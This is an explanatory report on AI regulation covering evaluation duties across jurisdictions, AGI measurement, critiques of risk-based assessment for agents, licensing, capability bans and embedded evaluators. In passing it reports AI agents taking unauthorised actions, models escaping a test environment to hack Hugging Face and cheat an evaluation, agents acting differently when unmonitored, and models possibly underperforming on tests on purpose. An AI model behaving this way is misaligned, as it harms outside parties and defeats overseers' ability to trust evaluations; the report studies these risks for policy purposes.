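Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on AI evaluation, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's, apply to the company that built the model. The researchers write in their abstract that nobody outside the EU has such a duty, but their own count includes South Korea's. In 90 of the 136 provisions, organisations can or must assess themselves.

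The method may exaggerate the pattern somewhat. The researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They also accepted documents that define only generative AI, which favours definitions by output. The main findings held when they removed the 12 documents that qualified only for that reason. But the sample was not random, and a count of provisions does not show how strongly each works in practice. None of Japan's rules in the study is legally binding, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

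According to Schwab and colleagues, these countries focus on uses because they cannot license or tax the companies that build the strongest models. They instead regulate the banks, employers, platforms and public bodies that use the models, mostly through authorities that existed before AI was a concern. This works quickly because, for example, a financial regulator already supervises its banks. But it covers only the harms that the regulator already handles, so a model failure that causes no fraud, data breach or service outage may not have to be reported.

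The explanation is persuasive for smaller countries but incomplete. South Korea had no frontier developer by the study's definition, yet it still set duties for model developers, which foreign companies must follow to sell there. A country's market therefore gives it some power over models built elsewhere, though Kenya has much less of this power than the EU.

### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests what advanced models can do, how much they help people cause harm and how well their safeguards hold. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten evaluation runs. Companies choose which models to submit, and the institute has no statutory mandate. It has no legal power to demand changes to a model or delay its release, even if it finds the model dangerous. Schwab and colleagues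 found 12 binding British provisions, split between the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and the Online Safety Act 2023, but none imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. British law therefore regulates uses and harmful content, while the government's technical work concentrates on capabilities.

China regulates generative AI mainly according to whether a company offers it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China, and exclude systems that a company or laboratory develops and uses without offering them to the public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm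 with the authorities. The measures set no compute threshold, so a modest public chatbot can face more scrutiny than a far more capable model used only inside a laboratory. China has also set numerical standards for acceptable performance, which the EU has avoided doing. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 calls for human reviewers to check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions and find at least 90% of them acceptable. The questions cover political content as well as discrimination and privacy, so a good score shows that a service follows the state's content rules, but is little evidence of whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

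## Why AGI-level capabilities strain the risk-based approach

Governments classify AI by its use, its training compute, its test results or its developer's revenue. All of these methods depend on predicting a system's likely harms. Prediction becomes harder as systems approach AGI-level capabilities, because they can do more kinds of work and work for longer without supervision.

### How researchers define and measure AGI

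A legal duty that began at AGI would need a definition that different testers could apply with the same result. Google DeepMind proposed one of the best-known schemes, Levels of AGI, in 2023. It rates a system's performance against that of people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults |
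| Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The scheme rates generality separately, but only as "narrow" or "general". It classed AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman and narrow, and ChatGPT as emerging and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way split in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. A finer scale would help a regulator, because an assistant that handles office work and a system that can do almost any job could both count as "general" under DeepMind's scheme.

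*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking, and gives models a single percentage score against that standard. The score combines ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, taken from a leading psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

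A single score can hide such gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks at GPT-4's general knowledge, where it earned full marks in four subjects and zero in the fifth, culture. The ordinary average is 80 out of 100. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so penalises a weak one heavily, is 6.3. (Strictly it would be zero, so the 6.3 depends on a tiny number that stands in for the zero.)

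Neither average would make a good legal threshold. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks needs to know whether a model can break into computers, and a model might be good at that without any long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychological definitions like these leave out the ability to act autonomously. They also don't specify whether a system has to perform unprompted.

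DeepMind's researchers dropped the single score in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing ten mental faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, and reporting a separate result for each. Each result is the percentage of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample.

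That baseline is lower than the "skilled adults" of 2023, so a system could pass one test and fail the other. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that existing benchmarks are too weak to produce reliable profiles. Even a reliable profile would cover only a system's capabilities and omit its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, which they consider important for safety.

Rules for AGI-level capabilities would require tests of the whole system, including its tools, because testing the model alone reveals less and less about how a product performs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If a law placed extra duties on models that scored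 above 80%, the test setup would determine whether it covered GPT-6 Astra. The AI Act has a version of this problem because it assigns systemic risk to models rather than to the systems people use.

### Where AI systems stand in December 2026

When ARC Prize launched that benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best models scored under 1%. When GPT-6 Astra was later tested, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

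Broader measures have also risen quickly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 was 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, compared with a trend of about 14 a year since September 2024.

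Benchmarks consist mostly of short, well-defined problems, so figures from real work are more useful for judging autonomy. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports such figures for research tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave its agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

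The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier the same month in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

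In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's position was less clear by the end of November, after Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported.

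The OpenAI and DeepMind figures can both be right, because completing tasks is different from speeding up a whole research programme. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly, the other 54% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). Checking the agents' work would reduce that gain. OpenAI's 46% also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which were probably more suitable for agents.

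Without help, OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks in that range, so they do not yet match skilled researchers on all of them. But their success rate doubled in seven months. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI that can replace top researchers will arrive at about the time the EU's high-risk rules first apply, in December 2027.

### Faroldi's argument against product-style assessment

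Federico Faroldi, a researcher at the University of Pavia who served on a working group for the EU's Code of Practice, thinks the trouble lies deeper than slow lawmaking. Faroldi (2024), in *A(G)I and Risk*, a talk, contrasts products with agents. An agent may find new means to a goal it has been given, adopt intermediate goals nobody expected, or even pursue a new final goal. Faroldi then goes through the steps of risk management under Article 9 and asks whether a provider could carry them out for an AGI:

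| Step | Faroldi's answer |
|---|---|
| Identify known and foreseeable risks | Impossible, because nobody knows exactly what an AGI will be able to do |
| Estimate their probability and severity | Probability is difficult to estimate, and no familiar scale fits a harm such as human extinction |
| Judge whether they are acceptable | Possible, because such risks should never be acceptable |
| Remove them by design | No method guarantees that an AI will pursue the goals its developer intended |
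| Control those that remain | An AGI with the wrong goals might take control itself |
| Inform users | Nobody can warn users of dangers that the developer cannot anticipate |
| Test the system | Nobody can safely deploy an AGI to find out whether it is dangerous |

Faroldi's *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026) extends the argument to agents that companies already sell, such as personal assistants and coding agents. The usual assessment requires a product to have a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity assessors can estimate. Faroldi argues that a sufficiently general agent has none of these.

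People value a general agent because it does whatever they need, which makes it hard to state a purpose that a risk assessor can use. Its provider could state the purpose as "helping users", but that is too broad to test against. A purpose narrow enough to guide the tests would be inaccurate because it would leave out much of what the agent is for.

**Misuse.** A coffee machine can go wrong in a small number of ways, and its maker can list them. An agent chains actions together in orders that its developer never considered. If it has 20 tools and can use any of them at each step, the number of possible ten-step sequences is

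20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³

or about 10 trillion. Checking one sequence per second would take roughly 325,000 years. The real number is far higher, because an email tool alone can send any message to any address.

It is harder to estimate how likely an AI agent is to cause harm than how likely a lift door is to fail, because the agent can learn, plan and change its surroundings, for instance by sending an email or starting a payment. Each change alters which harms are likely and how bad they would be. New abilities can also appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. An estimate of a model's abilities made before people discovered this technique would have been wrong afterwards, even though the model hadn't changed.

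Faroldi considers these failures conceptual, so more data and more careful testing would not remove them.

### Why Faroldi thinks the EU's rules for models inherit the problem

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires no stated purpose, which might address the first objection. Faroldi argues that the rest of the problem remains, because the definition of systemic risk still refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and the provider still has to identify dangers in advance. If nobody can list what a model might do inside an agent, classifying the result as a systemic risk does not help the provider identify those dangers.

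The Code of Practice tells providers to consider whether a model can operate autonomously, evade oversight, copy itself or plan far ahead, and whether it tends towards "lawlessness", meaning action without reasonable regard for legal duties. But Faroldi argues that the Code's safeguards suit a chatbot that answers and then stops. They include filtering inputs and outputs, cleaning training data and training the model to refuse certain requests.

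An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. For example, it could look up an employee's manager, copy the style of the manager's emails, draft an invoice and send it to the employee for payment. A filter that checks each step separately might find nothing wrong. Faroldi thinks filtering can't work at all for two of the Code's four specified risks, manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation can build up over many harmless-looking messages, and a model that people can no longer control has by definition got past the controls.

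This account is a little unfair to the law. The Act's definition also covers risks that arise from a model's reach or from harm that has already happened, so a risk can count as systemic on grounds other than foreseeability. Assessment also continues after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Code expects providers to test models with tools attached, model scenarios, monitor use after release and keep a safety margin for what they have failed to predict. In a test, for example, a provider might give an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and watch whether it starts pursuing the task in harmful ways. The Code also mentions limits on the actions a system can take.

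Gardhouse and colleagues nevertheless share part of Faroldi's concern. They find the Code much more useful against a single harmful response than against an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy. The European Commission maintains that the Act's existing definitions cover agents. They do, but the Act could still require the wrong tests for them.

### How well the argument holds

Risk assessors rarely list every sequence of events. Nobody has counted the routes a lorry could take through Europe, yet regulators can still require brakes, because many different accidents involve a failure to stop. An assessor can treat the agent with 20 tools in the same way. Suppose that only three of its tools can do serious damage directly, by paying money, sending messages outside the company or deleting records. About 8 trillion of the 10 trillion sequences use at least one of the three:

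20¹⁰ − 17¹⁰ ≈ 8.2 × 10¹²

A single rule that a person must approve every use of those tools covers all of them.

Anthropic's experiment with a small shop is a good test of this reply. In 2025, the company had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office, and later tried an improved version at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods customers used to derail the agent. Probably nobody could have predicted the order for live fish, but any shopkeeper could have predicted that customers would ask for free things, and a spending limit would have limited the losses from both the fish and the PlayStation.

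In *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, published by Faroldi's own research centre, Fina agrees that the three assumptions fail for general agents but still groups harms. Fina's method scores each risk by how it relates to an agent's autonomy, real-world effect, pursuit of goals and generality. For example, users may become emotionally attached to an agent that simulates a person. The method rates this risk as high, then as medium once the developer adds safeguards such as a limit on how close the simulated relationship can become. The scores are judgements and do not establish how often the harm would occur, but they show that assessors can organise an agent's risks without listing everything it might do.

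Grouping has limits too. An agent that can write and run code may be able to make a payment without using the payment tool, so the count of three dangerous tools could be wrong. People who must approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. And some harms come from several systems acting together. Pricing programs at German petrol stations raised margins because they in effect colluded, although each had a clear and narrow purpose. This case is also evidence against Faroldi's sharp distinction between products and agents, since a stable purpose did not make the harm easy to foresee.

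A second reply is that the law already governs people and companies whose possible actions nobody can list. A state tests a surgeon's competence, for example, restricts certain work to licence holders, and lets patients sue. Faroldi makes nearly the same observation but concludes that sufficiently general agents should be able to follow legal rules themselves. He reasons that law works on people because they can understand a rule and answer for breaking it.

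*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that a company could judge an AI agent as it would an apprentice, by building up evidence over time, but points out that nobody can punish an AI. This makes the comparison with employees imperfect. The law can still hold the company responsible for harm the agent causes, as it often does for harm caused by human employees, and this gives the company a reason to supervise the agent.

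Liability also depends partly on foresight. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a manufacturer's duty of care as a duty to take precautions against foreseeable harm, judged by the product's likely uses. A company could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. Lawmakers can rule out that defense by making companies pay for harm whether or not they were careless, as many countries do for certain dangerous activities. But compensation would be little help after a catastrophe whose damages no company could afford to pay.

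Finally, a company can restore a purpose by restricting the agent. Faroldi accepts this for a coding agent confined to a closed environment or a medical assistant that follows a fixed protocol. Somebody can then define correct behaviour and measure how far the agent departs from it, an idea he also sets out in an abstract in *Agentic AI* (2025). One of his proposed measures adds up the rules an agent breaks, weighted by how likely each violation is. Suppose an agent that only handles refunds breaks two rules in 10,000 test cases:

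| Violation | Cases | Assumed cost of each | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds a customer who is not entitled to one | 40 | €100 | €0.40 |
| Reveals another customer's personal data | 5 | €2,000 | €1.00 |
| Total | | | €1.40 |

This is the ordinary risk formula applied to an agent. If the company gives the same agent access to its bank account and tells it to improve profits, the €1.40 figure is no longer very useful.

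According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, risk assessors often refuse to approve behaviour they can't describe or guarantee, so many agents never get past the experimental stage. Companies usually respond by limiting an agent's actions until it fits a traditional assessment. Product-style assessment can therefore still be applied to a general agent, but it concludes that the company should not deploy the agent in that form. That may be the right decision for a hospital, but it gives up much of what makes the agent valuable, and competitors may be less willing to wait.

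Faroldi's claim that risk assessment is impossible for general agents is therefore too strong. Assessors can group harms, and liability and restrictions on use work without a complete list of what an agent might do. His objection to severity also leads to an unreasonable conclusion. If even the smallest chance of extinction were unacceptable, as the 2024 talk implies, a regulator would have to forbid any AI research that might conceivably cause it, and the other steps of the assessment would be pointless.

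A purpose as broad as "helping users" still does not tell a provider which tests to run, and the tests the EU AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems suit agents poorly. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which makes sense for a tool with right and wrong answers. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single decision is clearly correct.

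Faroldi is also right that an estimate made before release can go out of date. Article 9 partly allows for this by requiring providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. But it covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It may not cover harm that later emerges from an agent's interactions with people and other software. The deployer has the most control over what the agent can access but has relatively light duties.

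### Risks that arise before release

Restricting an agent works only if the agent can't get around the restriction. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been given a defined task, which was to complete an evaluation, but they left a closed test environment to cheat on it. This fits Faroldi's description of an agent that finds new means to a goal it has been given. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that experts called the incident a wake-up call and warned that more concerning behaviour might follow.

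The incident exposed a timing problem in Europe, where the AI Office sent its formal questions only after the attack. Whatever the Commission concludes, Hugging Face suffered the harm without having bought or deployed the models, so the usual chain of provider, deployer and affected person does not describe what happened.

Duties that begin when a company places a product on the market can come too late for a capable AI model. Unlike a toaster, which is harmless until someone plugs it in, a model can do damage as soon as its developer connects it to a computer network. It can also be valuable enough to steal before it has any customers. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that attackers could hijack the agents that AI companies use internally and turn them into trusted insiders with access to models and code.

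Internal use is already extensive. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Suppose a company finishes training its most capable model in March, sets thousands of copies to work on its own research with access to valuable systems, and releases the model in July. The AI Office would probably know that the model existed, because the provider has to notify it about training compute, but it might not receive the full safety report until July, after four months of internal use.

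The Act's exemption for research and testing leaves it uncertain how far Article 55 applies during those months. The exemption has a good purpose, since developers run many experiments and most endanger nobody. A university training a small model should not have to write a safety report for each attempt. The case for the exemption is much weaker when a company tests one of the world's most capable models, because the test itself can harm outsiders.

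Tests before release also provide less information about agents than about ordinary products. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research reporting that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they do not, so an evaluation is weaker evidence when a model shows signs of recognising the test. Even an accurate result applies only to the tools and permissions the agent had when tested. A customer may later connect it to a payroll system or let it give instructions to other agents. The provider's documents would still accurately describe the agent as released, but they would not cover what it can do with its new access and authority.

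## Ways to extend the rules from applications to capabilities

An agent's stated use reveals little once customers can connect it to new tools, so lawmakers need something else to trigger the rules. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019, later revised to cover the Commission's 2021 proposal) advises them to start with the risk they want to reduce and ask what causes it, rather than build a law around the term "artificial intelligence", which covers both game-playing programs and systems that diagnose eye disease. The cause of the risk may be the technical approach ("how it is made"), the application ("what it is used for") or the capability ("what it can do").

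### Combining use and capability

Schuett compares these causes against six requirements for legal definitions, drawn from EU and American law. A definition should leave out harmless cases, include harmful ones, be precise, understandable and easy to apply, and remain valid as technology changes. Definitions based on applications are good at leaving out harmless cases, but new uses keep appearing. Definitions based on capabilities adapt better to new technology but cover too much. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot is likely to need strict safety rules.

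Schuett therefore recommends combining several elements. Joining them with "and" makes a rule narrower. For example, a consumer law could cover virtual assistants that serve the public and can buy things, but not one that only reminds people of birthdays.

Joining the elements with "or" makes a rule wider, which suits weapons better. Suppose a law imposed extra duties if a product's use was on the high-risk list, or if its model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, whatever its stated use:

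| Product | Listed use? | Passes the weapons threshold? | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool with a small scoring model | Yes | No | High-risk duties |
| Writing assistant with a very capable model | No | Yes | Weapons duties |
| CV-ranking tool with the same capable model | Yes | Yes | High-risk duties for the tool's provider, weapons duties for the model's developer |
| Spam filter | No | No | None |

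The AI Act already has a similar structure, but its test for models compares them with the most advanced ones, using compute as a proxy, and is not tied to a specific danger.

Schuett doubts that anyone could define generality precisely enough for a law, and suggests naming capabilities that could lead to AGI instead. One is recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That definition is too broad, since it would cover a chess program that improves by playing against itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the same capability as a spectrum. At one end, companies use models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model builds its own successor without human involvement. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, considers only the far end too dangerous for any company to attempt. A legal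 threshold has to fall somewhere between the two ends.

### Duties that rise with measured capability

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed a central regulator that would sort models into tiers by indicators of capability and impose heavier duties on higher tiers. It argued that rules for the riskiest uses worked well when every AI system was built for a narrow job, but that general-purpose models can be misused in many fields at once, improve unusually fast and might evade human control.

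An invented scheme for biological weapons shows how the tiers could work. The provider would have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble weapons work, and an outside evaluator would repeat the study:

| Result | Added duty |
|---|---|
| Novices do no better than with a search engine | Report the result to the regulator |
| Novices succeed at least twice as often | Check the identity of customers who want help with advanced biology, and protect the model from theft |
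| Novices do as well as trained biologists | Wait for the regulator to approve the safeguards before release |

Such a threshold is hard to apply when studies are small. In the earlier hypothetical hacking study, the model tripled novices' success rate, but each group had only 40 people. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 8.5, which is too wide to tell whether the model passes a threshold of two. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be 2.2 to 4.2, and the model would clearly pass.

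The law therefore has to specify whether duties apply when the interval extends both above and below two. If duties began only when the whole interval was above two, a company could avoid them by running a small study. If they began whenever any part of the interval was above two, the law would cover some harmless models, but their providers would have a reason to pay for better studies.

The scheme can also fail if the company tests the model without the tools or extra training that a customer will later add. Any fixed threshold will need updating, and Wang and colleagues recommend that lawmakers set up from the start a way to revise it.

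### Licensing before training or release

Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a model until an authority approves. Under a power to block, the company may go ahead unless the authority stops it. The difference matters most when the authority is slow or short of staff, because delay holds back harmless models under a licence and lets dangerous ones through under a power to block.

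Amodei's proposals for American legislation would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Decisions to block would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The informal American controls of June 2026 had no such published procedure.

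*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's response. The group supports the testing and the power to block, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Amodei would also have the government stop models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The group would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap is probably easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and hours, but it restricts harmless research as well as dangerous research.

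An authority that decides whether to license a model before training cannot test it, so it must rely on the planned compute, results from earlier models and the developer's forecasts. It will therefore sometimes refuse a harmless project or approve a dangerous one. If it decides before release instead, it has much better evidence, but the developer may already have used the model internally for months. A licensing system for the most capable models would probably need approval at both points, and perhaps also before internal use.

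Licensing also favours companies that can afford the process, and Anthropic is one of them. That is a reason to examine Amodei's proposals carefully, though some of them would increase Anthropic's own legal risk. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas. He also wants companies that comply with the federal law to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with both points and thinks liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives.

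A national licence does not bind developers abroad. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. They disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely.

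### Bans on named capabilities

Some campaigners want to ban AGI, which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post, a lawyer objects that such a ban would come too late, since only extinction would prove that a system met the definition. The objection is slightly overstated, because courts can punish dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. But courts know a lot about what makes driving dangerous, and they have no comparable record for extinction.

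The lawyer accepts that ordinary laws often use vague terms. Society can survive a mistaken verdict, and the threat of prison discourages people from testing the limits. But a company that faces only fines can treat them as a business expense and stay just inside the wording, as multinationals do when they avoid tax. The lawyer guesses that multinationals get away with "maybe 80%" of what tax law was meant to prevent, which would be far too much for a ban on AGI.

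The post therefore recommends banning specific capabilities that come before the catastrophe, even if the company neither intended harm nor was careless. Its tentative examples are the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically. The approach is modeled on nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km.

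The comparison is looser than the post suggests. The plutonium and uranium figures are amounts that inspectors use to judge when missing material could be enough for a bomb, and the missile figure comes from an export-control arrangement. Neither is a ban on possession. There is also no measure of deception as reliable as weighing plutonium, and a model that is good at deceiving people might deliberately do badly on the test.

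A company may discover that a model has a banned capability only after training it. If possessing such a model were illegal, the company would break the law by accident and would have a reason not to look for the capability. Lawmakers could avoid this by banning deployment instead and requiring the company to secure the model and report what it found.

The lawyer doubts that the AI Act's list of prohibited practices is a good template, because it does not forbid developing the systems, relies on fines, and applies only after deployment has caused measurable harm. The last criticism is overstated, since the ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, requires no proof of harm. The new ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images already depends partly on what a system can do and how well its provider has safeguarded it.

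A ban on models that help make weapons could follow the same pattern, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can recognise a forbidden image at once but may need specialists and a long study to judge whether technical advice would work.

### Duties on the company

A rule can also apply to companies that train or use frontier models, whether or not they have released them. Such a rule would cover the months of internal use that a product law may miss. Companies might have to protect their models from theft, assess how their own staff use them, and give outside evaluators access. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken some of these steps voluntarily.

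Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company, and to have expertise, including in how tests can go wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and space in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

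METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

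Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes outside scrutiny more valuable. The company also has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk. A law could resolve this by requiring evaluators to send the full report to a regulator and publish a redacted version.

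In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both companies choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

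Anthropic took a different kind of company-level measure when it delayed training its next model, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that the company put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. No incident prompted the decision.

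The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, so this small effect doesn't make it a failure. But a law meant to slow AI progress would have to restrict something else.

Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. The AI Futures Project estimated how far each period would postpone two milestones if it applied to every new model:

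| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and nobody has yet observed the effect at a real company. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an inspector would have to verify that none of the company's researchers had used the new model to write code or plan an experiment. This is one reason to combine waiting periods with embedded evaluators.

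Voluntary measures fail most obviously when a company changes its mind. Anthropic set the standard its next model must meet and will decide when the model has met it, while its competitors can keep training. Compulsory duties would solve that problem but would still not cover dangers from outside the large companies, such as a specialised biological model built by a small laboratory.

### Faroldi's two paths for agents

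Faroldi, who argues that product-style assessment fails for general agents, proposes one approach for agents in restricted settings and another for general ones.

A provider can measure a restricted agent's risk as the difference between its results and those of an ideal agent in the same setting. Suppose an agent orders medicines for a clinic in a simulated month. The best possible orders would cost €10,000 and the agent's orders cost €10,600, so the gap is €600. A provider who doesn't know the best orders can instead count how often the agent breaks fixed rules, as in the earlier refund example. Standards bodies could turn either measure into a test that an authority could repeat. The result stops being valid when someone gives the agent new tools or a new job.

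General agents have no such fixed setting, so Faroldi would design them to follow the law, building on *Law-Following AI*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others. The agents would treat legal rules as reasons to act, as people can, rather than weighing the expected penalty against the gain. When training the agents, developers would have to separate information about what is right from information about what works.

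This approach would cover unforeseen situations. For example, an agent told to raise profits would refuse to fix prices with a competitor's agent, even if its provider had never tested it for that. But Faroldi acknowledges that observers cannot reliably tell whether an agent accepts a rule or merely obeys it. If so, a regulator could not confirm before release that an agent accepted rules in the way the law required. Laws also conflict between countries and often need interpretation, so even an agent that sincerely followed the law would sometimes get it wrong.

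Faroldi's near-term recommendations are more modest. The AI Office would commission a study of whether Article 9 works for agents already on sale. Standards for agents would measure rule violations over a whole series of actions, and the Code of Practice would require testers to look for harmful sequences of actions as well as harmful answers. A further study would cover liability for harm, including compulsory insurance and a duty on the developer to pay if nobody else can. These steps would be useful even if law-following design proved impossible.

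### Classifying scenarios instead of fields of use

Lawmakers could also keep the focus on use but make the categories finer. *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues on the draft Act of May 2023, proposes applying the four risk levels to scenarios, so the same system could be high-risk in one situation and minimal-risk in another. For example, an office agent that sorts holiday photos might be in the lowest category, but move to a higher one if a customer connected it to the payroll.

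The method comes from research on climate change. An authority assesses the hazard (such as biased training data), the values exposed to it, the vulnerability of the people affected, the measures that reduce the danger, and how these factors make each other worse. It then estimates likelihood and severity, and reads the risk level from a grid.

It then checks whether that level is proportionate. In simplified form, the formula is:

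W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

I is how much the rules for that level would interfere with the aim the system serves, and Wx is that aim's general importance. C is how important it is in this case to protect a competing value, and Wy is that value's general importance. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is acceptable. For a ban on software that predicts reoffending, they score the interference with public safety at 16 and the other three quantities at 4. This gives (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban is barely acceptable. If an official scored either C or Wy at 2 instead, the result would be 8 and the ban would be disproportionate.

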